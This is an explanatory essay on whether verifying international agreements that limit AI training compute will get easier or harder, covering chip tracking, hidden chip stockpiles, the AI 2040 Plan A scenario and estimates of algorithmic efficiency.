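# Will AI Verification Get Easier or Harder Over the Next Decade?

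## What AI verification checks and why it relies on computing power

Verification means checking that a party is keeping to an agreement, using evidence that party cannot easily fake. Arms control has depended on it for decades. Inspectors count missiles, seal stores of nuclear material and take samples at chemical plants. Researchers are now working out how states could check an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), and most of their proposals rely on tracking the specialised chips that developers need to build the most capable models. How well that will work in ten years depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with fewer chips and how quickly the tools for monitoring chips improve.

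A government that holds back its own AI development while a rival carries on may end up at a strategic disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that states may therefore refuse limits unless they can confirm that others observe them too.

### An example: a limit on training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow a training run above a set size. During training, chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits a large body of data. The agreement does not limit inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests.

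Each government would declare its large data centers and the training runs that took place in them. American officials would then have to confirm that China had described its declared runs accurately, and rule out undeclared runs in known or hidden data centers. Chinese officials would have to check the same things about the United States. Baker and colleagues call the party that shows its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. Each state would have both roles.

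No agreement of this kind between major powers is in force as of early December 2026. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The dialogue is also meant for sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

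The meeting did produce one understanding about AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that humans must take part in any major military action. Neither government has explained how this will work, writes Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such a rule is also close to the kind that is hardest to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated how well states could verify several families of possible agreements. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years of serious effort. They expected more for rules on what data centers compute, which states could not verify at the time of writing but could after the same five years of effort.

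### Why most proposals watch compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and the chips that supply it. A state that wanted to limit AI could monitor compute more easily than the other things that go into a model, such as data, code and engineers' ideas. Tens of thousands of chips fill a large building, draw a great deal of power, and have to be manufactured and delivered. Code and data fit on a drive and can be copied without a trace, and ideas spread through conversation.

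The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, gives five reasons to base verification on computing power, or compute. Developers of the most capable models need huge amounts of it. The hardware is bulky enough to detect. States can withhold chips from a buyer, which they cannot do with an algorithm that has already spread. Compute can be measured, in chips or in operations. Few firms supply it, so a tracking system needs the consent of relatively few players. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues note that electricity, another input that could be monitored, has far broader uses.

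The board concedes that the third of these arguments has a drawback. States already fight over chips because they can withhold them. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reports, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese firms rent. An agreement to count chips would have to work between two governments that are using the same chips as leverage.

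Examining the models themselves would be more direct, but the board judges that techniques for understanding what happens inside a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) are still too weak to prove much about it to another party. Counting the compute that went into a model is a substitute for knowing what it can do.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and thresholds

The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a chip. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total FLOP of a run to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed.

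Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data center chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. Large training runs get perhaps 40 percent of that from each chip, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 3,200.

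A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies to a training run or a cluster of chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Under both laws, developers add up and report their own compute, so neither law involves the kind of verification rival states would need.

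A treaty would also have to define what counts as training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general knowledge. The EU also counts later phases and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Two states using different conventions could accuse each other of cheating even if both reported honestly.

The law journal article finds a smooth relation between training compute and a model's average error, but a much rougher one between compute and practical abilities. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved abruptly. Better algorithms also lower the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models over time. The article recommends using thresholds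 to pick out models for closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the thresholds. A treaty limit has to do more than select models for scrutiny, because it forbids a training run outright, and the parties must renegotiate to change it.

### Three tasks

Any verification regime based on computing power has to find existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and check what known chips are doing.

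Existing chips are hard to find because manufacturers have sold them for years with no treaty in mind, and no inspectorate has a list of where they all went. The Verifier can start from the other side's declaration and compare it with sales records, satellite images and intelligence. Any chips or data centers it still doesn't know about are hidden capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of the proposals, argues that finding hidden capacity will be the first verification task to become unmanageable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Current methods can find a large data center, but it is unclear whether they would find a single rack of chips.

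New chips are easier to track because so few plants make them. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification recommends tracking chips rather than buildings for this reason, and because many data centers have nothing to do with training AI. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone, and wants states to be able to stop it.) With existing technology, inspectors could almost immediately start visiting data centers to count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. Smuggling and renting could both undermine a register of chips. A developer can rent chips in a third country without moving any of them, so the register would stay accurate but miss the change in who uses them.

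Even a full count of a data center's chips does not reveal whether a forbidden training run is going on inside, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. Satellites are little help, and Harack and colleagues conclude that the Verifier needs the other side's cooperation. MIRI lists some forms this cooperation could take. The data center could log what its chips do, and inspectors could repeat a sample of that work on hardware that both sides trust. Inspectors could also infer the kind of work from outside, since a large training run needs very fast links between its chips and differs from other work in its power draw and network traffic. Specialised verification devices might one day do this without exposing anyone's code or data.

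A regime is about as strong as the weakest of these tasks. Suppose the Verifier would catch a forbidden run in a known data center 90 percent of the time and chips diverted from the factory 80 percent of the time, but a hidden data center only 30 percent of the time. A government that wants to cheat and knows these odds will build the hidden data center, so the regime's real chance of catching it is 30 percent. Better inspections at known sites would not change that figure. Baker and colleagues make the general point and mention one exception, in which a cheater combines several small violations that are each too minor to notice, such as a little unreported time at declared sites and a small undeclared site.

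### What "easier" and "harder" mean

The answer to whether verification is getting easier depends on what one measures. Four measures cover most of what matters.

One measure of a verification system is the smallest violation that the Verifier can catch, expressed in FLOP or H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Many verification methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so a violation below that scale may be indistinguishable from statistical noise.

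Another measure is the chance of catching a violation of a given size. This means little without the false alarm rate, because an inspectorate that flagged every data center would catch every violator, but nobody would believe its accusations.

Timing also matters, both how many years a method needs before it is ready and how long a violation goes undetected. A training run takes months and produces a model that its owner can copy. An inspector who discovers the run a year later has evidence for a complaint but is too late to stop it.

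The last measure is cost and intrusion. Inspectors' salaries probably matter less than the information that inspections could expose. The location and size of a country's data centers can be sensitive, as can the models, data and code inside them. The UN board and Harack and colleagues both describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which what a state reveals to prove its compliance may help a rival spy on it or overtake it. Lower thresholds worsen this tradeoff because they bring smaller clusters, and eventually consumer hardware, under inspection.

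A single trend can push these measures in opposite directions. If chips become ten times as fast, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP that needed 32,000 chips needs 3,200. Inspectors then save money because they have a tenth as many chips to count for the same computing power. But the cheater also has fewer chips to hide, so if the limit stays at 10²⁶ FLOP, the Verifier has to look for much smaller sites.

Growth in the total number of chips can make a fixed limit on training runs harder to verify, even if inspectors remain equally accurate. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 percent of the computing power in a country's declared data centers. If the country has 1 million H100-equivalents, the unexplained 1 percent is 10,000, enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is under a limit of 10²⁶. If the stock grows to 10 million, the unexplained 1 percent could carry out a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,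 three times the limit. A threshold-level run, one just large enough to break the limit, would then fit within the inspectors' margin of error. If the largest training runs had also grown tenfold, a frontier-scale run, one about as large as the largest of its time, would be no harder to notice than before because it would take up the same share of the country's chips.

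## The case that verification is getting harder and the case that it will get easier

As chips multiply and improve, a fixed limit on training runs becomes harder to check. Some researchers conclude that tracking compute will work for only a limited time. Others expect monitoring devices and AI tools for inspectors to improve faster than methods for hiding chips.

### The closing-window argument

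An early version of the pessimistic forecast appears in Wiblin and Harris's *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), an interview with a researcher then at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Rob Wiblin, the host, worried that algorithms would become so efficient that a home computer could train a model that had once needed a supercomputer. The episode's written introduction puts that point "a decade or two" away, between 2033 and 2043. Heim was vaguer, mentioning 10, 20 and 30 years in passing while explaining that controls on compute gain time, and he gave no calculation.

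Chip tracking stops working against individuals once a home computer is enough to do what a treaty between states prohibits. It would stop working against governments sooner, because a government can hide far more than one computer. If a government can conceal 1,000 chips, the treaty is at risk as soon as 1,000 chips are enough.

Baker, Heim and colleagues warn that violations will become easier as chips and algorithms improve. Their verification methods cover violations that use thousands of chips, and with steady improvement some violations would eventually need fewer.

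In its strongest form, the closing-window argument runs as follows:

1. Developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given capability, because algorithms become more efficient and each chip does more work.
2. Ideas and code spread, so a government that wants to cheat gets most of these gains too.
3. A capability that is dangerous today will still be dangerous after the frontier has moved past it.
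4. Every way of finding chips has a detection floor, the smallest facility it finds reliably, and this floor falls more slowly than the number of chips a violation needs.
5. Therefore a dangerous violation will at some point fit below the detection floor, and from then on tracking compute cannot show that states are keeping to the agreement.

How long inspectors can detect violations depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, or about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and inspectors can find any site with more than 1,000 chips. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year and chip speed every two years, a violation will need only 1,000 chips in a little over three years. If efficiency doubles every two years and speed every three, that takes six years. (These rates are illustrative assumptions.) A new method that found sites of 100 chips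 would add about two years in the fast case and four in the slow one. A single breakthrough in detection would therefore only buy time, and inspectors would have to keep improving as fast as chips and algorithms do to continue detecting violations.

Heim partly answered the premise that old capabilities stay dangerous. In 2023 the compute behind the largest models was doubling about every six months, faster than the compute needed for a given result was falling. Someone with modest hardware would therefore get better models but fall further behind the leaders, who could use their lead for defence. That protection depends on the leaders continuing to advance, so an agreement that stopped them would let a cheater catch up.

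### The argument that verification will get easier

Harack and colleagues argue that research and policy work done now can lower the cost of verification and ease states' fears for their secrets, and so widen the range of agreements they can later accept. Their claim is about what governments could achieve if they invested, and few have started. Combined with the expectation that new devices and AI-assisted monitoring will outpace concealment, it gives this argument:

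1. Checking is difficult now mainly because states have hardly begun to build the tools for it.
2. Engineers can build those tools, including devices that attach to existing chips and do not require either side to trust the other's hardware.
3. Once an agreement starts, inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory, so hidden capacity stops growing while the hidden chips age.
4. A hidden project has to stay hidden for as long as it runs, and AI will make it cheaper to search records, images and testimony for inconsistencies.
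5. Therefore the chance of catching a dangerous violation in time will rise, even though a violation will need fewer chips.

The premise about engineering has some support. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every implementation problem they identified across six independent types of monitoring, which range from security features in chips to interviews with staff. But they expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, cheaters could get around the types that depend on hardware.

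Some of that work is under way. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that developers of monitoring devices have mostly agreed on a first product. One side declares what its chips are doing, and the other checks the declaration using devices added to the data center and a small separate cluster that can send out very little data. MIRI has published a similar design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, in which devices record the traffic between chips and inspectors examine a random sample of the records in an isolated facility. Nobody has yet tested either design against a government that controls the data center and wants to defeat the checks.

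All of these devices also watch chips that inspectors already know about, so the optimistic argument depends heavily on keeping hidden capacity small.

### Plan A's numbers

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate that hidden capacity. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) that ends badly. Its new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026 and describes how states could delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced the scenario, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The project thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

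In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, summarises the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that the other side can audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI matches the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

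Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained how enforcement would work in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country could shut down the other's new data centers. Chips might stop working unless the rival government regularly supplied a code, or each country might build its data centers on foreign soil where the other could seize them.

Alexander writes that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. The project's supplement on verification suggests removing the fast network that links racks of chips during training and limiting the data each rack can send, since answering users' requests requires sending far less than training does. Inspectors would also record traffic and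 repeat a sample of the work. Hidden chips limit what these measures can achieve. If 0.1 percent of the world's compute is unmonitored, making the monitored chips more than 1,000 times worse at training adds little, because a cheater would use the hidden ones.

The project's best-known figure is that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* first gives this as a share of all existing chips and later as a share of China's, which is a very different claim. The project's supplement on covert projects uses the world total. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The missing 1.5 percent appears to be the upper end of that range, rounded.

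The table compares the project's figures, using its projection of about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the estimated Chinese diversion | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden project assumed in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate of the diversion | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the estimated diversion | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
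| All chips outside the 98.5 percent | 3 million | 1.5% |

If China held a tenth of the world's chips by then, the median estimate of diversion would equal 7.5 percent of its stock and the high estimate 14 percent. A promise that the United States could audit 98.5 percent of China's chips would be far too optimistic. The hidden project in the scenario is also only a third the size of the paper's median estimate, although that estimate does not account for the chance that American intelligence finds the chips later.

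Smuggling estimates give a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the compute in the country then, and it exceeds the scenario's hidden project. Smuggled chips may sit in ordinary commercial data centers, where inspectors could find them. But Plan A relies on customer records to trace chips outside the largest sites, and those records are least useful when a buyer resells illegally.

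### Why a hidden project might need more than a decade

Plan A argues that the hidden project would be too slow to matter for years, and does not assume that inspectors would find it. Kokotajlo describes one version, in which the Chinese government smuggles chips to a site beneath a hydroelectric power station. Before the deal, about 100 million H100-equivalents, half the world's total, would be doing AI research, roughly 200 times as many as the hidden project has.

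The authors calculate that with so little compute, the project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Kokotajlo is less precise in the interview, saying that the leftover compute poses little threat for a couple of years but could do a great deal over decades.

In a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a project member estimates about a 10 percent chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by then. The project's members evidently worry more about the deal failing politically than about undetected cheating.

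These estimates would do little to reassure states that had agreed on a fixed limit. At the rates used earlier, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, 16 times a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden project could break such a limit within its first week. Plan A tolerates this because it compares the cheater with the declared projects, which keep advancing. An agreement to keep everyone below a fixed capability level would need much better detection.

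Kokotajlo also has an argument for people who think a hidden project would be faster. If it could reach superintelligence in two years, the declared projects, with far more compute, could do so in months, so anyone who fears small hidden projects should fear the present race even more. That is a reasonable case for making a deal, but it isn't evidence that the deal could be verified. If he is right that a faster hidden project implies faster declared ones, verification works less well as AI progress speeds up and depends less on compute, which is when states need the agreement most.

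### Where Plan A accepts the closing window

The project forecasts that by 2040, better lie detectors and monitoring that protects private data will provide confidence that no hidden AI project exists. But *Introducing Plan A* also warns that chips and algorithms will keep improving until academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI. Deals between governments that don't trust each other would then become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Alexander expects this within a few decades and cites it as a reason to finish the work that the deal is meant to allow.

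He does not think ordinary consumer devices are close to that point. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he argues that slow connections and limited memory make hundreds of small chips a poor substitute for one H100.

The plan is meant to delay the date by slowing algorithmic progress and letting declared developers advance mainly by adding chips, because a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but not a data center. But if the deal collapsed, the added chips would mean everyone could race with much more compute than before. Kokotajlo says a developer that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033.

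### What critics say

Several critics doubt that hidden projects would stay slow. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argues, without giving a calculation, that researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm that makes modest hardware sufficient for superhuman AI. Another replies, also without a calculation, that roughly 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so a small project would be unable to use most of what it copied.

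The first commenter would restrict the spread of research and place Chinese officials in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. That would keep a dangerous algorithm from the public, but another reply points out that both governments would know it and either could run it in secret. So secrecy might slow the spread of efficient algorithms without helping the two governments verify each other's restraint.

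In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the chips accumulating in declared data centers under the deal are like fuel waiting for a spark. If inspectors took several days to detect a violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied the model elsewhere before the rival destroyed the data center. So inspectors have less time to detect a violation as declared compute grows, even if the monitoring devices get better. Plan A addresses this by publishing logs from research clusters as the work happens, so that rival companies and governments can look for problems. Kokotajlo thinks this would work faster than monthly visits by auditors, who might also fail to recognise dangerous research.

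The blogger 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that observing AI research doesn't settle what it means. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts might disagree about whether AI research has taken a dangerous turn. The plan leaves such disputes to bargaining between governments that can each destroy the other's investments. Kokotajlo replies that even this would be better than the present situation, and that the project would welcome a better procedure.

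1a3orn also objects to how much the monitoring could expose. If most of the economy runs on AI, a government that can inspect the chips can inspect nearly everything people do with them. Plan A reserves some computing power for services that keep no record of users' requests, but 1a3orn finds no mechanism that would make governments honour this. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with much more of this private computing. If he is wrong, better verification would require a loss of privacy that many states and citizens might not accept.

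Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that *AI 2040* assumes the political change on which everything else depends. He reports that its authors individually give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance, while 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. These odds don't count against the technical estimates, but they do affect the optimistic forecast, because the supply of untracked chips keeps growing until an agreement begins.

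### The factual questions that divide the forecasts

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters that researchers can measure, at least roughly:

- How quickly does the number of chips needed for a given capability fall? It also matters whether small clusters get the full benefit. If most advances pay off only at large scale, a hidden project could need a decade or more.
- How small a site can inspectors find, and is that size shrinking steadily? An occasional breakthrough would add only a few years.
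- Could a cheater link many small sites into one training run? The total number of missing chips would then matter more than the size of any building.
- How many chips will be untraced when an agreement begins, and will production stay concentrated enough for inspectors to follow the rest? Even for smuggling into China through 2025, the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom.
- When will monitoring devices withstand a government that has them in its own buildings? Plan A allows one to two years to prepare the equipment, while Baker and colleagues describe research problems that are still unsolved.
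- Will AI help inspectors more than it helps the people hiding chips? Both sides can use it to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.
- Can a government get a dangerous capability from a model that anyone can download? If so, it may not need a large training run at all, and counting chips would miss the violation.

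## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Developers can train a model of a given capability more cheaply each year, for two reasons. Better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations needed for training, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar, which is a gain in price-performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) illustrates the combined effect with a program that recognises objects in photographs with 93 percent accuracy. Training such a program cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

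Let a be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year, and h the factor by which price-performance improves. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP and costs K₀ dollars to train today, then after t years:

- compute needed = C₀ / aᵗ
- cost = K₀ / (a × h)ᵗ

If a is 3 and h is 1.5, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 243 over five years, and its cost would fall by a factor of about 1,800.

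Analysts know h fairly well. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023 (90 percent range, 36 to 66 percent). Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, so the gain in real training runs may differ.

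But inspectors count chips, and performance per chip has risen faster than performance per dollar because each chip now costs more. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and does roughly 200 times the work. For the same amount of computing, a cheater's budget would have shrunk by a factor of 37 and the number of chips to hide by a factor of 200.

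Estimates of *a* range from about 1.5 to 60. The table shows how three values of *a* would change the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and how many H100s a 90-day run would need. It doesn't account for improvements in chips.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (a) | Compute needed after 5 years | Compute needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (4,200 H100s) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (560 H100s) |
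| 3× | 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP (130 H100s) | 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP (less than one H100) |
| 10× | 10²¹ FLOP (less than one H100) | 10¹⁶ FLOP (one H100 for 25 seconds) |

The last entry is hard to believe, and a rate of 10 probably could not last a decade. But even among lower rates the difference is large, since a violation in ten years would need hundreds of chips at a rate of 1.5 and only one at a rate of 3.

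### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers estimate *a* from existing models. For each model they need the training compute, a measure of capability and a release date. Many developers keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so researchers have little data.

In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch researcher Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. The first is to pick a level of capability, find the AI models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to their compute over time. The second is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time. The first method needs fewer assumptions but often relies on a handful of AI models. The second uses more of the data but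 gives a wrong answer if the assumed relationship is wrong.

Until recently, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 3× a year. It came from a 2024 paper by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That paper covered only pre-training and assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false, and correcting for it could change the estimate by close to a factor of ten.

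Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They then assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is the improvement that extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so differences in their scores reflect the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Using this value, they calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. For those models, the compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

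The result depends heavily on k. It would be 4× with the Llama 2 family alone and 20× with Llama 3.1. The full range across the three families is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the line-drawing method to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a rate of 16× or 60× a year, depending on how one averages the results for different capability levels. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make such rates more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which works out to about 40× a year.

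However, the results for single capability levels range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. A commenter takes this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and adds that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. The post's overall guess is 20×, lower than its headline figure, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, counting all phases of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from one day to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a factor of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. The evidence supports the claim that the compute needed falls by some multiple every year, but it can't support a treaty provision that depends on knowing which multiple.

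### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates give one rate for training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training small models with old and new techniques. Together, the new techniques it tested made training only 7.9× more efficient. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested techniques still gave a total gain of less than 100×, while the 2024 paper had implied 22,000× over the same period.

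Their explanation is that a few innovations reduce compute by a much larger factor in large training runs. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If that gap keeps widening at the same rate, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350 at the scale of large models in 2023.

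A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data also helped more at large scale. These two changes make up 88 percent, measured in orders of magnitude, of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. That progress averages 2.1× a year.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same research to separate progress at a fixed compute scale from progress at the frontier. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold (3.5× a year) for developers who kept increasing their compute, but 155-fold (1.9× a year) for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer.

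The experiments were tiny. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for frontier models rely on extrapolating the measured trend across several orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements since 2023 and ran no experiments on training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains partly overlap, and together they made training 1.57 times more efficient each year. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They did not test synthetic data.

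If efficiency gains are smaller at smaller scales, the formula C₀ / aᵗ overstates how fast the compute needed for a small, hidden violation falls. The first tenfold reduction would take less time than the next, because each reduction moves the run to a scale where the newest techniques help less. Gains from data could partly offset this slowdown.

A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would still be millions of times larger than Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so it would keep most of the transformer's advantage. Further progress would depend on whether the next major innovations need more compute than the hidden project has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough compute to use them, so progress at fixed compute would stall. But it points out that developers who face a long-term limit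 on compute might look for algorithms suited to small runs, as academic labs do. A government with a hidden cluster would have the same incentive, and much more money than a university.

Forethought concludes that a fixed cap on the size of training runs would last longer than the usual 3× figure implies. It is less optimistic about Plan A, in which declared training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while governments hold back algorithmic progress. A more efficient algorithm has a bigger advantage in larger runs, so researchers would easily notice it.

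### A fixed capability and a relative lead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given capability as its cost falls. The performance effect is that an actor can reach higher capabilities with the same budget. Both happen at once, so by the time smaller developers reach a capability, the largest have reached higher ones.

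Suppose declared developers have enough chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP and a hidden project has enough for 10²⁵. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency triples every year for everyone and nobody adds chips. One possible agreement bans a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Another allows declared developers to advance, provided they stay far ahead of any project outside the agreement.

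After two years the banned capability takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the hidden project can supply. After three years it takes 3.7 × 10²⁴, so the hidden project can break the ban with compute to spare, and the first agreement has failed. The second agreement is as secure as when the parties signed it, because the declared developers still have 100 times as much compute as the hidden project and have gained just as much from better algorithms.

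If a ban targets a fixed capability, its compute threshold therefore has to keep falling, as *The Closing Window* (2026) also argues. If an agreement instead aims to preserve a relative lead, inspectors need to show only that hidden chips remain a small share of the total. The lead could even widen if the largest efficiency gains come only at large scale.

However, a lead is worth less at the performance ceilings that Pilz and colleagues describe, where further improvement makes no practical difference and smaller actors catch up. AI reached that point in reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s.

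Some capabilities may also favour the attacker so strongly that a better model is no defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that designs toxic agents, for which even a much stronger model might not find cures. Such models don't necessarily need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. For threats of this kind, the access effect is what matters, however far ahead the declared developers are.

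### Whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic research

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so an agreement that limits compute might also reduce *a*. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how many chips they have needed so far. It lists 36 innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, it estimates the total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware.

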